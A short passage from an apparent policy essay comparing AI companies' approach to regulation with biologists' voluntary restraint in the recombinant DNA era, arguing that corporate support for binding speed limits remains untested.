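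So the developers may have stronger motives than the biologists did and still show less restraint. A company that wants a rule for everyone can keep going at full speed until the rule exists, truthfully explaining each time that its rivals haven't stopped. The biologists could stop first because they had little to lose by stopping. The developers' motives therefore improve the prospects for a binding law more than for voluntary promises.

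The AI companies' support for a law is also untested. Harvard supported a federal DNA bill in 1978 only until an amendment made it less useful to the university. The companies will face a similar test if Congress moves toward a vote on a speed limit that would bind them too. Reporters can then compare what company leaders wrote in September with what their lobbyists ask for.
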